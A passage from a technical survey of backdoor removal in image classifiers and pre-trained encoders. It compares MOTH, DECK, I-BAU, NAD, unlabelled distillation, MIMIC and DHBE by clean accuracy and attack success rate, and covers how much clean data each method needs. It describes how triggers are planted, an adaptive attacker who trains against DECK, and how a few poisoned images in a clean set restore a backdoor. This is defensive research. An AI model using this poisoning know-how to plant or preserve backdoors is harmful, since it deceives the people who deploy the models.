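| Blended, CIFAR-10 | 99.96% | 12.26% | 0.00% |
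| SIG (waves), CIFAR-10 | 93.30% | 17.72% | 3.97% |
| WaNet (warping), CIFAR-10 | 99.55% | 0.62% | 0.64% |
| WaNet (warping), faces | 99.08% | 8.91% | 8.12% |
| Clean-label, CIFAR-10 | 98.36% | 8.34% | 4.22% |
| DFST, STL-10, easiest for DECK | 97.67% | 60.89% | 2.67% |
| DFST, STL-10, hardest for DECK | 98.89% | 86.56% | 12.33% |

MOTH did as well as DECK against warping, even though warping doesn't fit MOTH's assumptions. DECK's advantage over MOTH comes mostly from networks with DFST backdoors. DECK cleared 10 of the 16 networks by the strict 5% threshold of Xu and colleagues, and five of the six it missed had DFST backdoors.

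MOTH mainly lengthens the patch distance, and DECK the whole-image distance. On the ResNet20 network, MOTH raised the patch distance from 53.49 to 109.70, while DECK raised it only to 64.29. The whole-image distance rose from 22.62 to 34.60 with DECK and to 25.92 with MOTH. On a network that recognizes house numbers, MOTH shortened the whole-image distance from 36.40 to 27.48. The researchers exclude patch triggers from DECK's scope and recommend MOTH for those. A defender who doesn't know what the trigger looks like would therefore need both methods, but the researchers don't report running one after the other, and the second repair might undo part of the first.

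DECK was tested against an attacker who knows about it and applies it while poisoning the network, so that the backdoor has to survive the hardening. These aims conflict because a backdoor needs a short distance to the target class and DECK keeps lengthening it. With 20% of the data poisoned, the attacker got an ASR of 60.43% and a clean accuracy of 83.64%, about eight points below a normal network. With 50% poisoned, the ASR rose to 74.94%, but accuracy fell to 67.86%, which a victim would probably notice. Running DECK again on the finished networks reduced the ASR to 9.94% and 4.42% respectively. The test used only one small network and one way of optimising the trigger, so a better attack may exist.

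### Newer work

All the evidence for MOTH and DECK as repair methods comes from the group that developed them, although it tested them on poisoned networks from NIST. Work from 2025 and 2026 that uses or tests distance enlargement seems to be scarce, so it is unclear how well the methods would work against recent attacks, in larger networks or when other groups run them. I-BAU and NAD both did worse when other groups ran them, and the same could happen with MOTH and DECK.

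Some recent papers use similar names for different ideas. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) addresses natural triggers, but to detect backdoors rather than remove them. When its method searches for a given class's trigger, it penalises patterns that produce the features of ordinary images of that class, which steers the search towards a planted trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) uses "weight orthogonalisation" to remove backdoors from language models. It estimates the direction in which a trigger shifts the model's activations and edits the weights to cancel that shift, so it needs examples with the trigger and doesn't involve class distances.

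## How many labelled clean examples the methods need

All three families of repair start from a set of clean examples with correct labels. In most experiments this set is 5% as large as the training set and comes from the same source. A defender with fewer or worse examples can't expect the same results.

### What the labels do

In adversarial training, the label is the answer the network should still give after someone alters the image. I-BAU uses labels both to find the pattern that moves the network's answers furthest from them and to train the network to move its answers back. Neural Cleanse needs less label information during its search, because it pushes images towards a candidate class and only has to leave out those that already belong to it. But when it stamps the recovered pattern on a picture of a cat and retrains the network, the label provides the correct answer. SAU trains only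 against errors that the original and repaired networks share, and it also uses labels to determine what counts as an error.

Distillation depends on labels less directly. NAD's student minimises the sum of two losses. The classification loss needs labels and keeps the student accurate on its task. The other loss, the distance between the student's attention maps and the teacher's, needs only images and changes the features the student uses. The maps come from the earlier layers, so without labels the final layer, which turns features into class scores, would get no training. The defender also needs labels to fine-tune the teacher and to decide when to stop training.

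MOTH uses labels to sort the images by class. It needs images of both cats and dogs to find one pattern that makes the network classify cats as dogs and another that does the reverse. It needs the labels again when it retrains the network on images stamped with these patterns. For MOTH, the number of images in each class therefore matters more than the total.

### What 5% means in images

The same percentage can mean very different amounts of data per class. Each cell below gives the total number of images, then the average per class.

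| Share of training set | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | German traffic signs (43 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 / 50 | 392 / 9 | 500 / 5 |
| 5% | 2,500 / 250 | 1,960 / 46 | 2,500 / 25 |
| 20% | 10,000 / 1,000 | 7,842 / 182 | 10,000 / 100 |

MOTH's developers used 100 images of a class to estimate a single distance. A defender with 5% of CIFAR-100 has a quarter of that.

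Classes can also differ in size. Huo and Wolter's poisoning figures for the traffic signs imply that the 50 km/h sign has about 2,000 training images, roughly two and a half times the average. A random 5% sample would contain about 100 of these and far fewer of the rarer signs.

### Repairs with less data

Li and colleagues varied the size of the clean set for the six attacks in the first section. With 1% of the training data, NAD left an average ASR of 35.93% and lost 4.69 points of accuracy. With 5%, it left 7.22% and lost 2.66 points, and with 20% it removed the backdoors almost completely. Mode connectivity repair did about as well at 20%, while plain fine-tuning was still about 10 points worse. Fine-pruning hardly improved beyond its result at 5%.

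A method that works with 5% clean data can fail with 1%. In Huo and Wolter's tests, FT-SAM left BadNets with an ASR of 2.10% with 5% clean data, but about 80% with 1%. Adversarial neuron pruning, which removes the units most sensitive to small disturbances of the network, left a similar ASR for the Narcissus attack with 1%, though it also did badly against that attack with 5%. Huo and Wolter's own method had the best worst-case result for every amount of clean data they tried, but it also needs the poisoned training data.

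I-BAU performed better with very few images. Zeng and colleagues tested it and other defences against the Trojan watermark on CIFAR-10, where the undefended network had 84.92% accuracy and a 99.96% ASR. One of the other defences, DeepInspect, trains a generative network to reconstruct triggers. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in per cent.

| Clean images | Neural Cleanse | DeepInspect | Fine-pruning | NAD | I-BAU |
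|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 78.39 / 6.53 | 80.63 / 10.07 | 81.36 / 99.58 | 46.80 / 7.12 | 82.21 / 6.96 |
| 500 | 78.24 / 25.66 | 80.17 / 1.14 | 78.10 / 85.68 | 38.50 / 9.08 | 80.07 / 5.20 |
| 100 | 84.10 / 99.92 | 69.51 / 1.12 | 73.00 / 97.80 | 36.14 / 5.76 | 76.90 / 4.00 |

I-BAU reduced the network's accuracy by 2.7 points with 2,500 clean images and by 8.0 points with 100, while the ASR stayed between 4% and 7%. With 100 images, Neural Cleanse preserved accuracy but did not remove the backdoor. NAD's low ASR means little here because its network misclassified more than half of ordinary images. Zeng and colleagues found NAD very sensitive to the attack and to the data augmentation.

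This sweep covers only one attack, the one on which I-BAU did best in the main CIFAR-10 tests. In those tests, the smooth trigger kept an ASR of 18.30% even with 5,000 images, so it would be unwise to conclude that 100 images are enough in general.

The same number of labelled images can give different results on different tasks. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) gave six repair methods 2,500 labelled images each and averaged the results over six attacks, with 14 poisoned networks per attack. Fine-tuning left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 21.31% on CIFAR-10 and 54.87% on the traffic signs. NAD left 11.26% and 31.83%, and I-BAU left 10.47% and 5.27%. The 2,500 images were a larger share of the training set for the traffic signs than for CIFAR-10, so that share alone is a poor guide to how well a repair will work. Part of the gap comes from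 the SIG attack, which the researchers had to make much stronger to plant it in the traffic-sign networks.

### What the theory adds

A repaired network may resist the pattern on the defender's images and still fail on new ones. Zeng and colleagues limit how often this can happen for a linear classifier, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of the input values. With probability at least 1 − ξ,

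error rate on new images with the pattern ≤ R + 2B(X + C)/√n + 3√(ln(1/ξ)/2n).

Here n is the number of clean images. R is the share of them that the classifier gets wrong, or gets right by less than a chosen margin, when they carry the pattern. B is the limit on the size of the weights, X is the limit on the length of an input, and C is the limit on the size of the pattern.

The last term accounts for the risk that the defender's clean set is unrepresentative. At ξ = 0.05 (95% confidence), it is about 0.37 for 100 images, 0.16 for 500, 0.07 for 2,500 and 0.05 for 5,000. With 100 images, a classifier that made no errors on the clean set could still, by this term alone, fail on about 37% of new images. Halving the term takes four times as many images.

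The middle term is much larger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so its length can be as much as √3,072, or about 55. With I-BAU's limit of C = 10, and with B set to 1 for illustration, the term is 2 × 65/√5,000, or about 1.8, for 5,000 images. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Bringing this term down to 0.1 would take about 1.7 million images. Smaller weights would also lower it, but they shrink the margins too, which tends to raise R.

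For deep networks, Zeng and colleagues prove a separate bound that includes the product of the most each layer can stretch its input. If ten layers can each double it, the product is 1,024. Even if the product is only 1, the bound's other factors come to at least 24 for 5,000 images of CIFAR-10 size and a margin of 1. In practice, to claim resistance to every pattern within the limit, the defender would also need R for the worst pattern, which a search inside a deep network may miss.

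The theory gives a reason to expect more images to help, but it doesn't specify how many would guarantee that the backdoor is removed. Both bounds also assume that the clean images come from the same distribution as the images the network will process later, and a defender may not be able to obtain such images.

### Why would the defender have such a set?

Someone who downloads a model usually gets the weights but not the training data. Pang and colleagues therefore call the usual requirement of 1–5% labelled data unrealistic. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) notes that separate clean datasets can also be difficult to obtain for cybersecurity tasks. Researchers don't have this problem in their experiments because they have the whole dataset and plant the backdoor themselves, so they know which examples are clean and can set some aside.

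Anyone who wants to use a classifier needs labelled data anyway to test whether it works. *PBP* (2024), a paper on malware classifiers, describes a common scenario in which a customer outsources the training and checks the result on a held-out validation set. That check doesn't reveal a backdoor, but the customer could use the same set to repair the classifier.

The reply is weaker on the number of examples, because testing takes fewer than repair. With 400 random test images, less than 1% of the size of CIFAR-10's training set, a customer can measure an accuracy of 85% to within about 3.5 percentage points. A customer who uses those images for repair has none left for an unbiased test of the result. A good test set also represents the customer's own inputs, which may differ from the supplier's training data.

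A company that trained the model itself may be able to extract a clean set from its poisoned data. In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), repair methods worked about as well with a clean subset split from a tenth of the poisoned training set as with 5% clean data. This only helps a defender who has the training data and can reliably separate clean examples from poisoned ones.

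### Clean images from elsewhere

If the original data are unavailable, the defender can collect similar images. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests how this affects purification by keeping the clean set at 5% and changing its source. It compares held-back CIFAR-10 images with images of altered brightness, synthetic images from generative models, and ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR-10's size. The table gives clean accuracy, then ASR, for BadNets.

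| Repair | Held-back | Altered brightness | Synthetic | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 88.72 / 1.90 | 88.23 / 1.57 | 86.19 / 3.23 | 76.42 / 1.67 |
| FT-SAM | 90.20 / 1.22 | 89.72 / 1.58 | 87.82 / 0.83 | 79.66 / 0.80 |
| SAU | 86.79 / 0.68 | 87.58 / 1.73 | 88.50 / 0.42 | 79.87 / 0.78 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 89.03 / 1.28 | 86.91 / 0.28 | 88.44 / 0.46 | 82.74 / 0.00 |

The backdoor disappeared with every source of images, but accuracy was 6 to 12 points lower with the ImageNet photographs than with held-back images. Pruning reduced accuracy the least, presumably because it changes less of the network. Synthetic images worked well on CIFAR-10 but very badly on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The network's accuracy there was 15.39% after FT-SAM removed the BadNets backdoor.

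BadNets is an easy attack in this set-up, so its low ASRs prove little. With the ImageNet photographs, FT-SAM left the blended attack with an ASR of 10.07%. Unfamiliar images sometimes removed a backdoor better than clean images from the training set did, for example when the researchers fine-tuned against the blended attack. They suggest that such images push the weights further from their starting point, which is also the idea behind D3. For other attacks, unfamiliar images made the ASR less predictable.

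Wei and colleagues propose a way to recover some of the accuracy. Before the repair, their method, Guided Input Calibration, adjusts each borrowed image x by a small change ε that minimises

loss(f(x + ε), y),

where f is the backdoored network, y is the correct label and no pixel value may change by more than 0.1. The adjusted images look more like training data to the network. Fine-tuning on the ImageNet photographs then gave an accuracy of 85.06% instead of 76.42%, and FT-SAM on Tiny ImageNet reached 39.62%.

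Letting a backdoored network guide the adjustment is risky. The easiest way to make it more confident that a picture shows an aeroplane might be to add something like the trigger, and training on the result would strengthen the backdoor. The cap of 0.1 is meant to prevent this, and Wei and colleagues report that the adjusted images did not resemble poisoned ones. The ASR rose in some tests, but only slightly (from 0.80% to 1.31% for FT-SAM on BadNets). An attacker who expected this step could choose a trigger that fits under the cap, and the blended and warping attacks already make fairly small changes.

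### A few poisoned images in the clean set

A contaminated set is more dangerous than an unfamiliar one. A poisoned image has the trigger and the attacker's label, so training on it teaches the network the backdoor again. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on a traffic-sign network with a BadNets backdoor, where the attack success rate (ASR) was 97.4% without repair.

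With 1,000 clean images, I-BAU lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 12.58%, but when 8 of the 1,000 were poisoned, the ASR was 81.82%. Neural Cleanse was less sensitive, but 30 poisoned images raised the ASR after its use from 18.83% to 62.67%. The researchers explain that I-BAU uses fewer images that carry the reconstructed trigger with a correct label, so a few poisoned images can more easily outweigh them.

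In this test, the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training data. A defender who took 1,000 images from it at random would get about 50 poisoned ones, and would still have about 8 after catching five out of every six.

People can't reliably catch poisoned examples. In the *META-SIFT* study, human inspectors were good at spotting images with wrong labels but still missed many. On clean-label attacks and others that alter only the image, they did about as well as chance. Automated filters could do worse than chance. In one BadNets test, choosing the images closest to their class average gave a set that was 63% clean, compared with 66.7% for random selection.

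The paper's own method, also called META-SIFT, looks for a split of the data where a network trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Poisoned images follow different rules from clean ones, so the split should separate them. Zeng and colleagues report that the selected sets were completely clean under a wide range of attacks, but most of those attacks were not designed to defeat the method. The method also needs the poisoned training set, which someone who downloaded a model doesn't have.

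### Wrong labels and missing classes

Published experiments on backdoor repair seem to provide little evidence about the effects of accidental labelling errors or unbalanced sets. The closest figure in *META-SIFT* is for a different task, training a network on data with 20% random label errors. The method used there also relies on a small trusted set, and accuracy fell from 91.18% to 81.84% when 20 of the 100 trusted examples had wrong labels.

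The loss functions suggest that the effect of a wrong label on a repair depends on which class it names. If a cat is labelled "dog", I-BAU trains the network to call it a dog with or without the pattern, which lowers accuracy but doesn't favour the attacker's class. If the cat is labelled "aeroplane", the attacker's class, the same step strengthens the backdoor. SAU would treat the network's correct answer, "cat", as an error and penalise it. A few random mistakes are probably tolerable in a set of 2,500 examples, but they matter more in a set of 100.

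The defender can find many accidental labelling errors by checking images where the suspect model confidently predicts a different class from the label. This doesn't work for poisoned images, because the backdoored model predicts the attacker's label.

Some triggers work on only one class of images, as in the 59 street-sign networks used to test MOTH. If the clean set contains no images of that class, the search can't find the trigger and the training can't correct it. The network may also become worse at recognising the class, since nothing in the repair trains it to keep doing so.

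### Putting a clean set together

For a task like CIFAR-10, 250 labelled clean images per class is a sensible target. With 50 per class, the result depends heavily on the method and the attack. The defender should collect images for each class separately instead of sampling at random, and spend extra effort on the rare classes.

He should also hold some images back from the repair, say 500 of 2,500, with every class represented. He needs them to decide when to stop NAD, to check during MOTH whether accuracy has fallen too far, and to estimate fairly the accuracy that remains after any method. With 500 images, he can measure an accuracy of 85% to within about 3 points. Testing the network on the same 500 before and after the repair gives a more precise comparison than using two different sets.

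The defender should not get the images and labels from the model's supplier, who may have poisoned them, knowingly or not. Collecting them from the websites the supplier used is not much safer, because the defender may pick up the same images an attacker planted for the supplier. Photographs that the defender takes and labels himself are the best choice, even if they look somewhat different from the training data. That difference mostly lowers the model's accuracy, which he can measure, whereas poisoned images can leave the backdoor in place without his tests revealing it.

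## Removal without labels or without clean data

Someone who downloads an image classifier may collect plenty of photographs but have nobody to label them. A customer of a hospital or face-recognition company may get no images at all, for privacy reasons. Both can still repair a backdoored model by using its own predictions in place of the missing labels and synthetic inputs in place of the missing images.

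### Unlabelled images of the right kind

A backdoored network classifies clean images well, so its predictions on them can replace labels. Pang and colleagues freeze the backdoored network as the teacher and train a student to match its predictions on 2,500 unlabelled images. If none of the images contains the trigger, the teacher never produces its backdoored response, so the student has no examples of that response to learn from.

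The student copies the teacher's probabilities for all classes, not just its first choice. Suppose the teacher gives a picture scores of 6 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for aeroplane. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 88%, 12% and 0.2%. Dividing the scores by a "temperature" T first makes the smaller values easier to learn from: with T = 4, they become 55%, 33% and 12%. The student minimises

average over the images of KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities),

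where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. It is zero when they are equal. No label appears anywhere in this loss.

The student's starting weights matter as much as the loss. Pang and colleagues start with a copy of the teacher and replace a random selection of weights in each layer with new random values. If they replaced none, the student would already match the teacher's outputs on every image, so the loss would be zero and training would not remove the backdoor. If they replaced all the weights, the student would have to learn the whole task from 2,500 images. Replacing only some should break the link between the trigger and the target class but keep enough of the old features for the student to recover the task.

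The network is a ResNet-18, a standard network with one initial layer, eight blocks of layers and a final classifying layer. The replaced share of weights is 1% in the initial layer and the first two blocks, 3% in the next two blocks, 9% in the two after that, 27% in the last two and 10% in the final layer. This replaces about a fifth of all weights, and roughly nine tenths of the replaced weights are in the last two blocks, which are by far the largest.

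Early layers detect edges and textures that every class needs, and Pang and colleagues argue that a student can't easily relearn these by matching probabilities. Their comparison of three patterns, all with about a fifth of the weights replaced, supports this:

| Replaced share | Average clean accuracy | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with depth | 91.59% | 3.74% |
| Same in every layer | 91.39% | 3.87% |
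| Falls with depth | 86.30% | 2.11% |

Replacing too much of the early layers lowers accuracy by five points. But the recommended pattern is barely better than replacing the same share of every layer, so a defender with a different network probably doesn't need to search for the ideal share in each layer. The total share replaced matters more in principle, and Pang and colleagues did not vary it. Replacing a fifth worked for their network, but a backdoor that is harder to remove might require replacing more.

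### How it compares with methods that use labels

The main test covers six attacks: BadNets, blended noise, an input-dependent attack, a clean-label attack with patches, SIG and WaNet. Every method had 2,500 clean images, and only the student in the last two rows used no labels. Each cell gives average clean accuracy, then average ASR, in per cent.

| Repair | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
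| None | 92.74 / 97.18 | 97.91 / 97.48 |
| Fine-tuning | 91.98 / 21.31 | 99.81 / 54.87 |
| Fine-pruning | 92.25 / 22.55 | 99.72 / 51.82 |
| Mode connectivity repair | 87.69 / 3.04 | 99.68 / 27.19 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 90.14 / 1.56 | 95.84 / 16.29 |
| NAD | 91.82 / 11.26 | 99.83 / 31.83 |
| I-BAU | 91.19 / 10.47 | 99.75 / 5.27 |
| Unlabelled, 2,500 images | 91.59 / 3.74 | 97.05 / 0.54 |
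| Unlabelled, 5,000 images | 92.11 / 4.87 | 98.16 / 1.26 |

On CIFAR-10, the two methods with a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the unlabelled method both lost more accuracy. The unlabelled method did especially well against the clean-label attack, reducing its ASR to 1.81%, compared with 97.14% for fine-tuning and 52.74% for NAD. Its worst result was an ASR of 9.86%, against WaNet.

On the traffic signs, the student was less accurate because it had no labels. Most of the other methods used their labels to correct mistakes the original network made, and their accuracy rose to almost 100%. The student learned only from the teacher, so it had nothing with which to correct the teacher's mistakes. Its accuracy was 97.05%, and it made about twelve times as many errors as the network repaired with I-BAU.

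On a ten-class subset of ImageNet with four of the attacks, the unlabelled method left an average ASR of 2.4%, close to the 1.7% for fine-tuning and 1.6% for NAD, which take less compute. The unlabelled method kept the highest accuracy, 78.9%.

The method was weaker when the attacker had poisoned more of the training data. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, it left an attack success rate of 3.0% at a poison ratio of 10% and 19.3% at a ratio of 20%. I-BAU left 2.0% at the higher ratio. Pang and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning biases the teacher towards the target class even on clean images, and that the student inherits this bias.

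### Unlabelled images of another kind

A teacher gives class probabilities for any image, even one outside its classes. A CIFAR-10 network might give a photograph of a wolf probabilities of 70% dog, 20% cat and 10% deer, and a student can learn something about dogs from those probabilities. Pang and colleagues therefore tried to repair their CIFAR-10 networks with 2,500 traffic signs, 2,500 photographs from Tiny ImageNet, and a more varied set of 20,000 photographs from 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives the ASR for each attack.

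| Attack | CIFAR-10 images | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet | Varied ImageNet set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.00% | 11.30% | 4.47% | 3.03% |
| Blended | 4.90% | 6.68% | 61.75% | 11.87% |
| Input-dependent | 1.96% | 1.62% | 1.52% | 1.52% |
| Clean-label, with patches | 1.81% | 3.49% | 1.95% | 1.46% |
| SIG | 0.91% | 0.98% | 14.58% | 17.79% |
| WaNet | 9.86% | 83.89% | 7.62% | 22.60% |
| Average ASR | 3.74% | 17.99% | 15.32% | 9.71% |
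| Average clean accuracy | 91.59% | 82.59% | 91.06% | 91.99% |

Photographs of other objects preserved accuracy well. In the last section, fine-tuning a BadNets network on *labelled* ImageNet photographs left its accuracy 12 points lower than fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 images did. Here, accuracy with Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images differed by less than one point. The set-ups differ, but a plausible reason for the gap is that fine-tuning on images from another dataset adapts the network to those images, whereas distillation only trains it to keep matching the teacher's outputs. Accuracy fell by ten points with traffic signs, apparently because they are too unlike CIFAR-10 images.

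The reduction in ASR is less reliable than the accuracy. The blended-noise backdoor largely survived when the defender used Tiny ImageNet images, and WaNet largely survived when the defender used traffic signs. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether he has picked the wrong images for it. He can't detect this from accuracy, which was 92.88% for the blended attack even though the ASR was still 61.75%.

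When Pang and colleagues kept the number of borrowed images at 2,000 but drew them from more classes, the ASR tended to fall. Using more photographs from either ImageNet source, however, raised the ASR for the blended attack, SIG and WaNet, all of which change the image only slightly. Pang and colleagues suspect that some internet photographs contain faint noise similar to these triggers, which would bring out the teacher's backdoored response. But doubling the number of CIFAR-10 images, which come from the same source as the teacher's training data, also raised WaNet's ASR, from 9.86% to 16.67%. Perhaps the extra training lets the student match the teacher more closely, including its backdoor.

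The teacher's full set of probabilities helps the student more when the images are unfamiliar. When the student learned only the teacher's top prediction, average accuracy with Tiny ImageNet fell from 91.06% to 88.77% and the ASR rose slightly. With CIFAR-10 images, average accuracy fell by about one point, but the average ASR also fell, to 2.77%, mainly because the ASR for WaNet fell to 3.16%.

### An earlier method that still needs some labels

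Karra and Ashcraft (2022), in *SanitAIs*, used unlabelled images without a separate teacher. Their loss combines the usual classification loss on a small labelled set with a penalty if the network's prediction for an unlabelled image changes when the image is randomly distorted (by rotating it or changing its colours, say). They tested this on CIFAR-10 networks with a small patch or a photo filter as the trigger, using 5%, 10% or 20% of the labelled training data. The method preserved accuracy and removed the triggers better than fine-tuning, NAD and two other methods.

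Without any of the labelled CIFAR-10 data, the method failed to remove the trigger and the network performed poorly, probably because the loss then required only consistency. A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly consistent, so consistency alone doesn't preserve the task. It also doesn't ensure that the backdoor is removed, because a network with a backdoor can be consistent on every image without the trigger. Unlabelled images can therefore supplement a small labelled set in this method, but not replace it. For a filter that affected only one class, the additional images improved clean accuracy but did not consistently help remove the trigger.

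### Encoders, which have no classes

A pre-trained encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called its features, which other people use to build classifiers for their own tasks. Developers usually train the encoder on unlabelled images, by making it give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture and different features to different pictures. An attacker can plant a backdoor that makes the encoder give every image containing the trigger features like those of, say, a ship. Any classifier later built on that encoder with "ship" as one of its classes inherits the backdoor.

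Trigger inversion is awkward here because there is no list of target classes to search. Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, use distillation. Their method, MIMIC, trains a student from random weights on about 2,000 clean images, with three terms in the loss:

- The student's features should point in the same direction as the teacher's.
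- The student should pass the same test as in the encoder's original training, which is to recognise two versions of one picture as similar.
- Its attention maps should match the teacher's, as in NAD.

For the third term, MIMIC estimates the mutual information between each layer's output and the encoder's final features, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. It gives more weight to layers with higher mutual information. These are mostly the last layers, since each layer can only pass on what it received from the one before.

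Han and colleagues built classifiers on the repaired encoders and attacked the classifiers. For BadEncoder, an attack that edits the encoder directly, MIMIC lowered the average ASR over six combinations of training data and task from 97.67% to 8.14%. For a second attack, which poisons the training images, MIMIC lowered the ASR from 50.68% to 9.84%. MEDIC, the best of seven competing methods, lowered the ASR to 13.95% and 10.57% respectively, and its accuracy was about 11 and 8 points lower than MIMIC's.

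Repairing encoders attacked with BadEncoder raised average accuracy slightly, from 76.30% to 76.77%, but only because the two tasks that involve reading house numbers gained about seven points each. The other four lost between 2.0 and 3.8 points. The repaired encoders for house numbers also kept the highest ASRs, 12.31% and 18.05%. Han and colleagues point out that a clean classifier may also put 10–20% of triggered images in the target class. That is plausible because their trigger, a 10×10 white square, hides about a tenth of a 32×32 image.

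Distilling on clean images doesn't guarantee a student free of the backdoor. In one experiment, a student that started from random weights still ended with an ASR of 69.04% when trained with only the first two terms of the loss. Han and colleagues attribute this to copying the final features in full.

They also report that repairing an unpoisoned encoder does little harm. But the accuracies they give for three such encoders after repair (81.33%, 75.32% and 72.22%) match those for the corresponding poisoned encoders to two decimal places. That is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one set of figures may be a copying error, and the claim needs an independent check.

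### No images at all: DHBE

A defender without images has to make some. *DHBE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, to produce inputs on which the student's and teacher's outputs differ. The student is trained to match the teacher on these inputs, and the two steps repeat until few differences remain. Random noise would be a poor choice of input, because two networks may give the same outputs on noise and still differ on photographs.

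Unlike real images, a generator that searches for any input on which the student and teacher disagree may also produce inputs that set off the backdoor, which the student then learns. When Yan and colleagues ran this kind of distillation by itself on many triggers, the students had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and up to 98% for some triggers.

DHBE therefore adds a penalty for backdoor-like behaviour. It looks for the student S that minimises

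D(T, S) + λR(S),

where T is the backdoored teacher. The first term is the disagreement,

D(T, S) = average of ‖T(x) − S(x)‖₁,

where x is a synthetic image and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the two networks' class scores. The second is the student's sensitivity to small patches,

R(S) = average of ‖S(x) − S(x + p)‖₁,

where a second generator produces the patch p. This generator looks for patches that change the student's scores the most. The penalty involves only the student's own answers with and without the patch, so the defender needs neither the correct class nor the attacker's target.

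The number λ sets the weight given to sensitivity, and Yan and colleagues use 0.1. If the disagreement is 0.5 and the sensitivity is 8, the total is 0.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.3. If the student stops reacting to the strongest patch, the sensitivity might fall to 1 and the disagreement rise to 0.7, for a total of 0.8. Training therefore favours dropping the backdoor, even though the student then differs more from the teacher. A student that gave the same scores to every input would have zero sensitivity, but its disagreement would be very large.

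Training goes as follows:

1. Copy the teacher's weights into the student, and start both generators from random weights.
2. Generate 128 images and 128 patches, add each patch to an image at a random position, and update the student to lower D + λR. Do this three times.
3. Update the image generator to raise D.
4. Update the patch generator to raise R.
5. Return to step 2, for 15,000 rounds in total.

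At the start, the student and teacher are identical, so their disagreement is practically zero and the penalty causes most of the change in the student. As the penalty pushes the student away from the teacher, the first term starts to restore whatever was useful.

Yan and colleagues justify the penalty by comparing distances. Turning the CIFAR-10 images of one class into those of another changes each image's pixel values by a total of 870 on average, and by 283 for the closest pair of classes, cats and dogs. A patch of 5×5 pixels in three colours can change them by at most 75. A good classifier should therefore rarely need to change its answer because of such a patch, and a student that ignores the patch should lose little accuracy. However, the penalty also acts on natural triggers. This helps security but may remove shortcuts that the network uses to classify ordinary images.

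### How well DHBE works, and what it costs

The main test used nine backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, made with three attacks (BadNets, clean-label and Trojan) and three patch sizes (2×2, 3×3 and 5×5 pixels). Some of the smaller triggers worked only about half the time even before repair. Yan and colleagues gave the two methods marked with an asterisk the identity of the target class.

| Repair | Labelled clean images | Clean accuracy | ASR |
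|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.95% | 87.31% |
| Fine-tuning | 2,000 | 90.57% | 14.31% |
| Fine-pruning | 2,000 | 91.85% | 30.63% |
| Mode connectivity repair | 2,000 | 90.20% | 2.72% |
| NAD | 2,000 | 90.62% | 3.60% |
| Neural Cleanse* | 1,000 | 93.43% | 19.66% |
| Generative distribution modelling* | 1,000 | 94.19% | 0.27% |
| DHBE | 0 | 94.27% | 1.59% |

DHBE reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of all nine backdoors to below 5% without using any data, and it lost less accuracy than any other method. Only generative distribution modelling, which reconstructs a range of possible triggers instead of one, had a lower ASR, but it was given the target class.

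DHBE reduced accuracy more on harder datasets. With a 5×5 trigger, accuracy fell from 77.29% to 75.17% on CIFAR-100 and from 68.51% to 64.29% on Mini-ImageNet, which has larger pictures. The ASR was below 3% on both. On a recogniser for 100 faces, accuracy fell by less than a point, but the ASR with a 3×3 trigger was still 6.49%.

Yan and colleagues also tried to reactivate the BadNets backdoors by stamping several copies of the trigger on each image. With nine copies, the average ASR rose from 3.57% to 62.24% after NAD and from 0.05% to 1.20% after DHBE. DHBE therefore seems to have removed the network's sensitivity to these patches, while NAD only weakened it until one patch was not enough to change the prediction.

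The main cost is time. One repair took about six hours on a 2018 graphics card, an Nvidia 2080 Ti, and involved 45,000 updates of the student. The student in the method of Pang and colleagues needs about 1,000. On the other hand, a defender has little to tune. Values of λ from 0.01 to 0.2 worked, as did learning rates over a similarly wide range. (Even with λ at zero, the ASR fell to 8.9% in one test. The student still processed the patched images in that version, and this shifted the running averages it uses to scale its activations.)

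All of these triggers were patches, the kind the penalty is designed for. The patch generator made 5×5 squares in the main tests. Yan and colleagues also describe larger versions, including one whose output covers a whole CIFAR-10 image, but they tested DHBE only against patch attacks. Triggers that cover the whole picture can, by their own formulas, change it far more. A pattern blended in at 20% strength can change a CIFAR-10 image by up to 614 in total, which is more than the distance between cats and dogs. A SIG wave of the usual strength can change it by about 170. A generator allowed to make changes that large could produce patterns that really turn one class into another, and a student trained to ignore them would probably lose accuracy.

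### What the methods take on trust

Pang and colleagues assume that the teacher classifies clean images correctly. The student learns any mistakes the teacher makes on them. These may include deliberate errors as well as accidental ones, if the attacker has made the teacher misclassify some kind of ordinary image that the defender has collected.

They also assume that the images contain no triggers. A photograph of a cat with the checkerboard does harm in a labelled set only if somebody has labelled it "aeroplane", but in an unlabelled set the teacher supplies that label, so even a correctly collected photograph is enough to teach the student the backdoor if it contains the trigger. Han and colleagues report that MIMIC still lowered the ASR when a quarter of its clean set was poisoned, but they tested this on an encoder, not a classifier.

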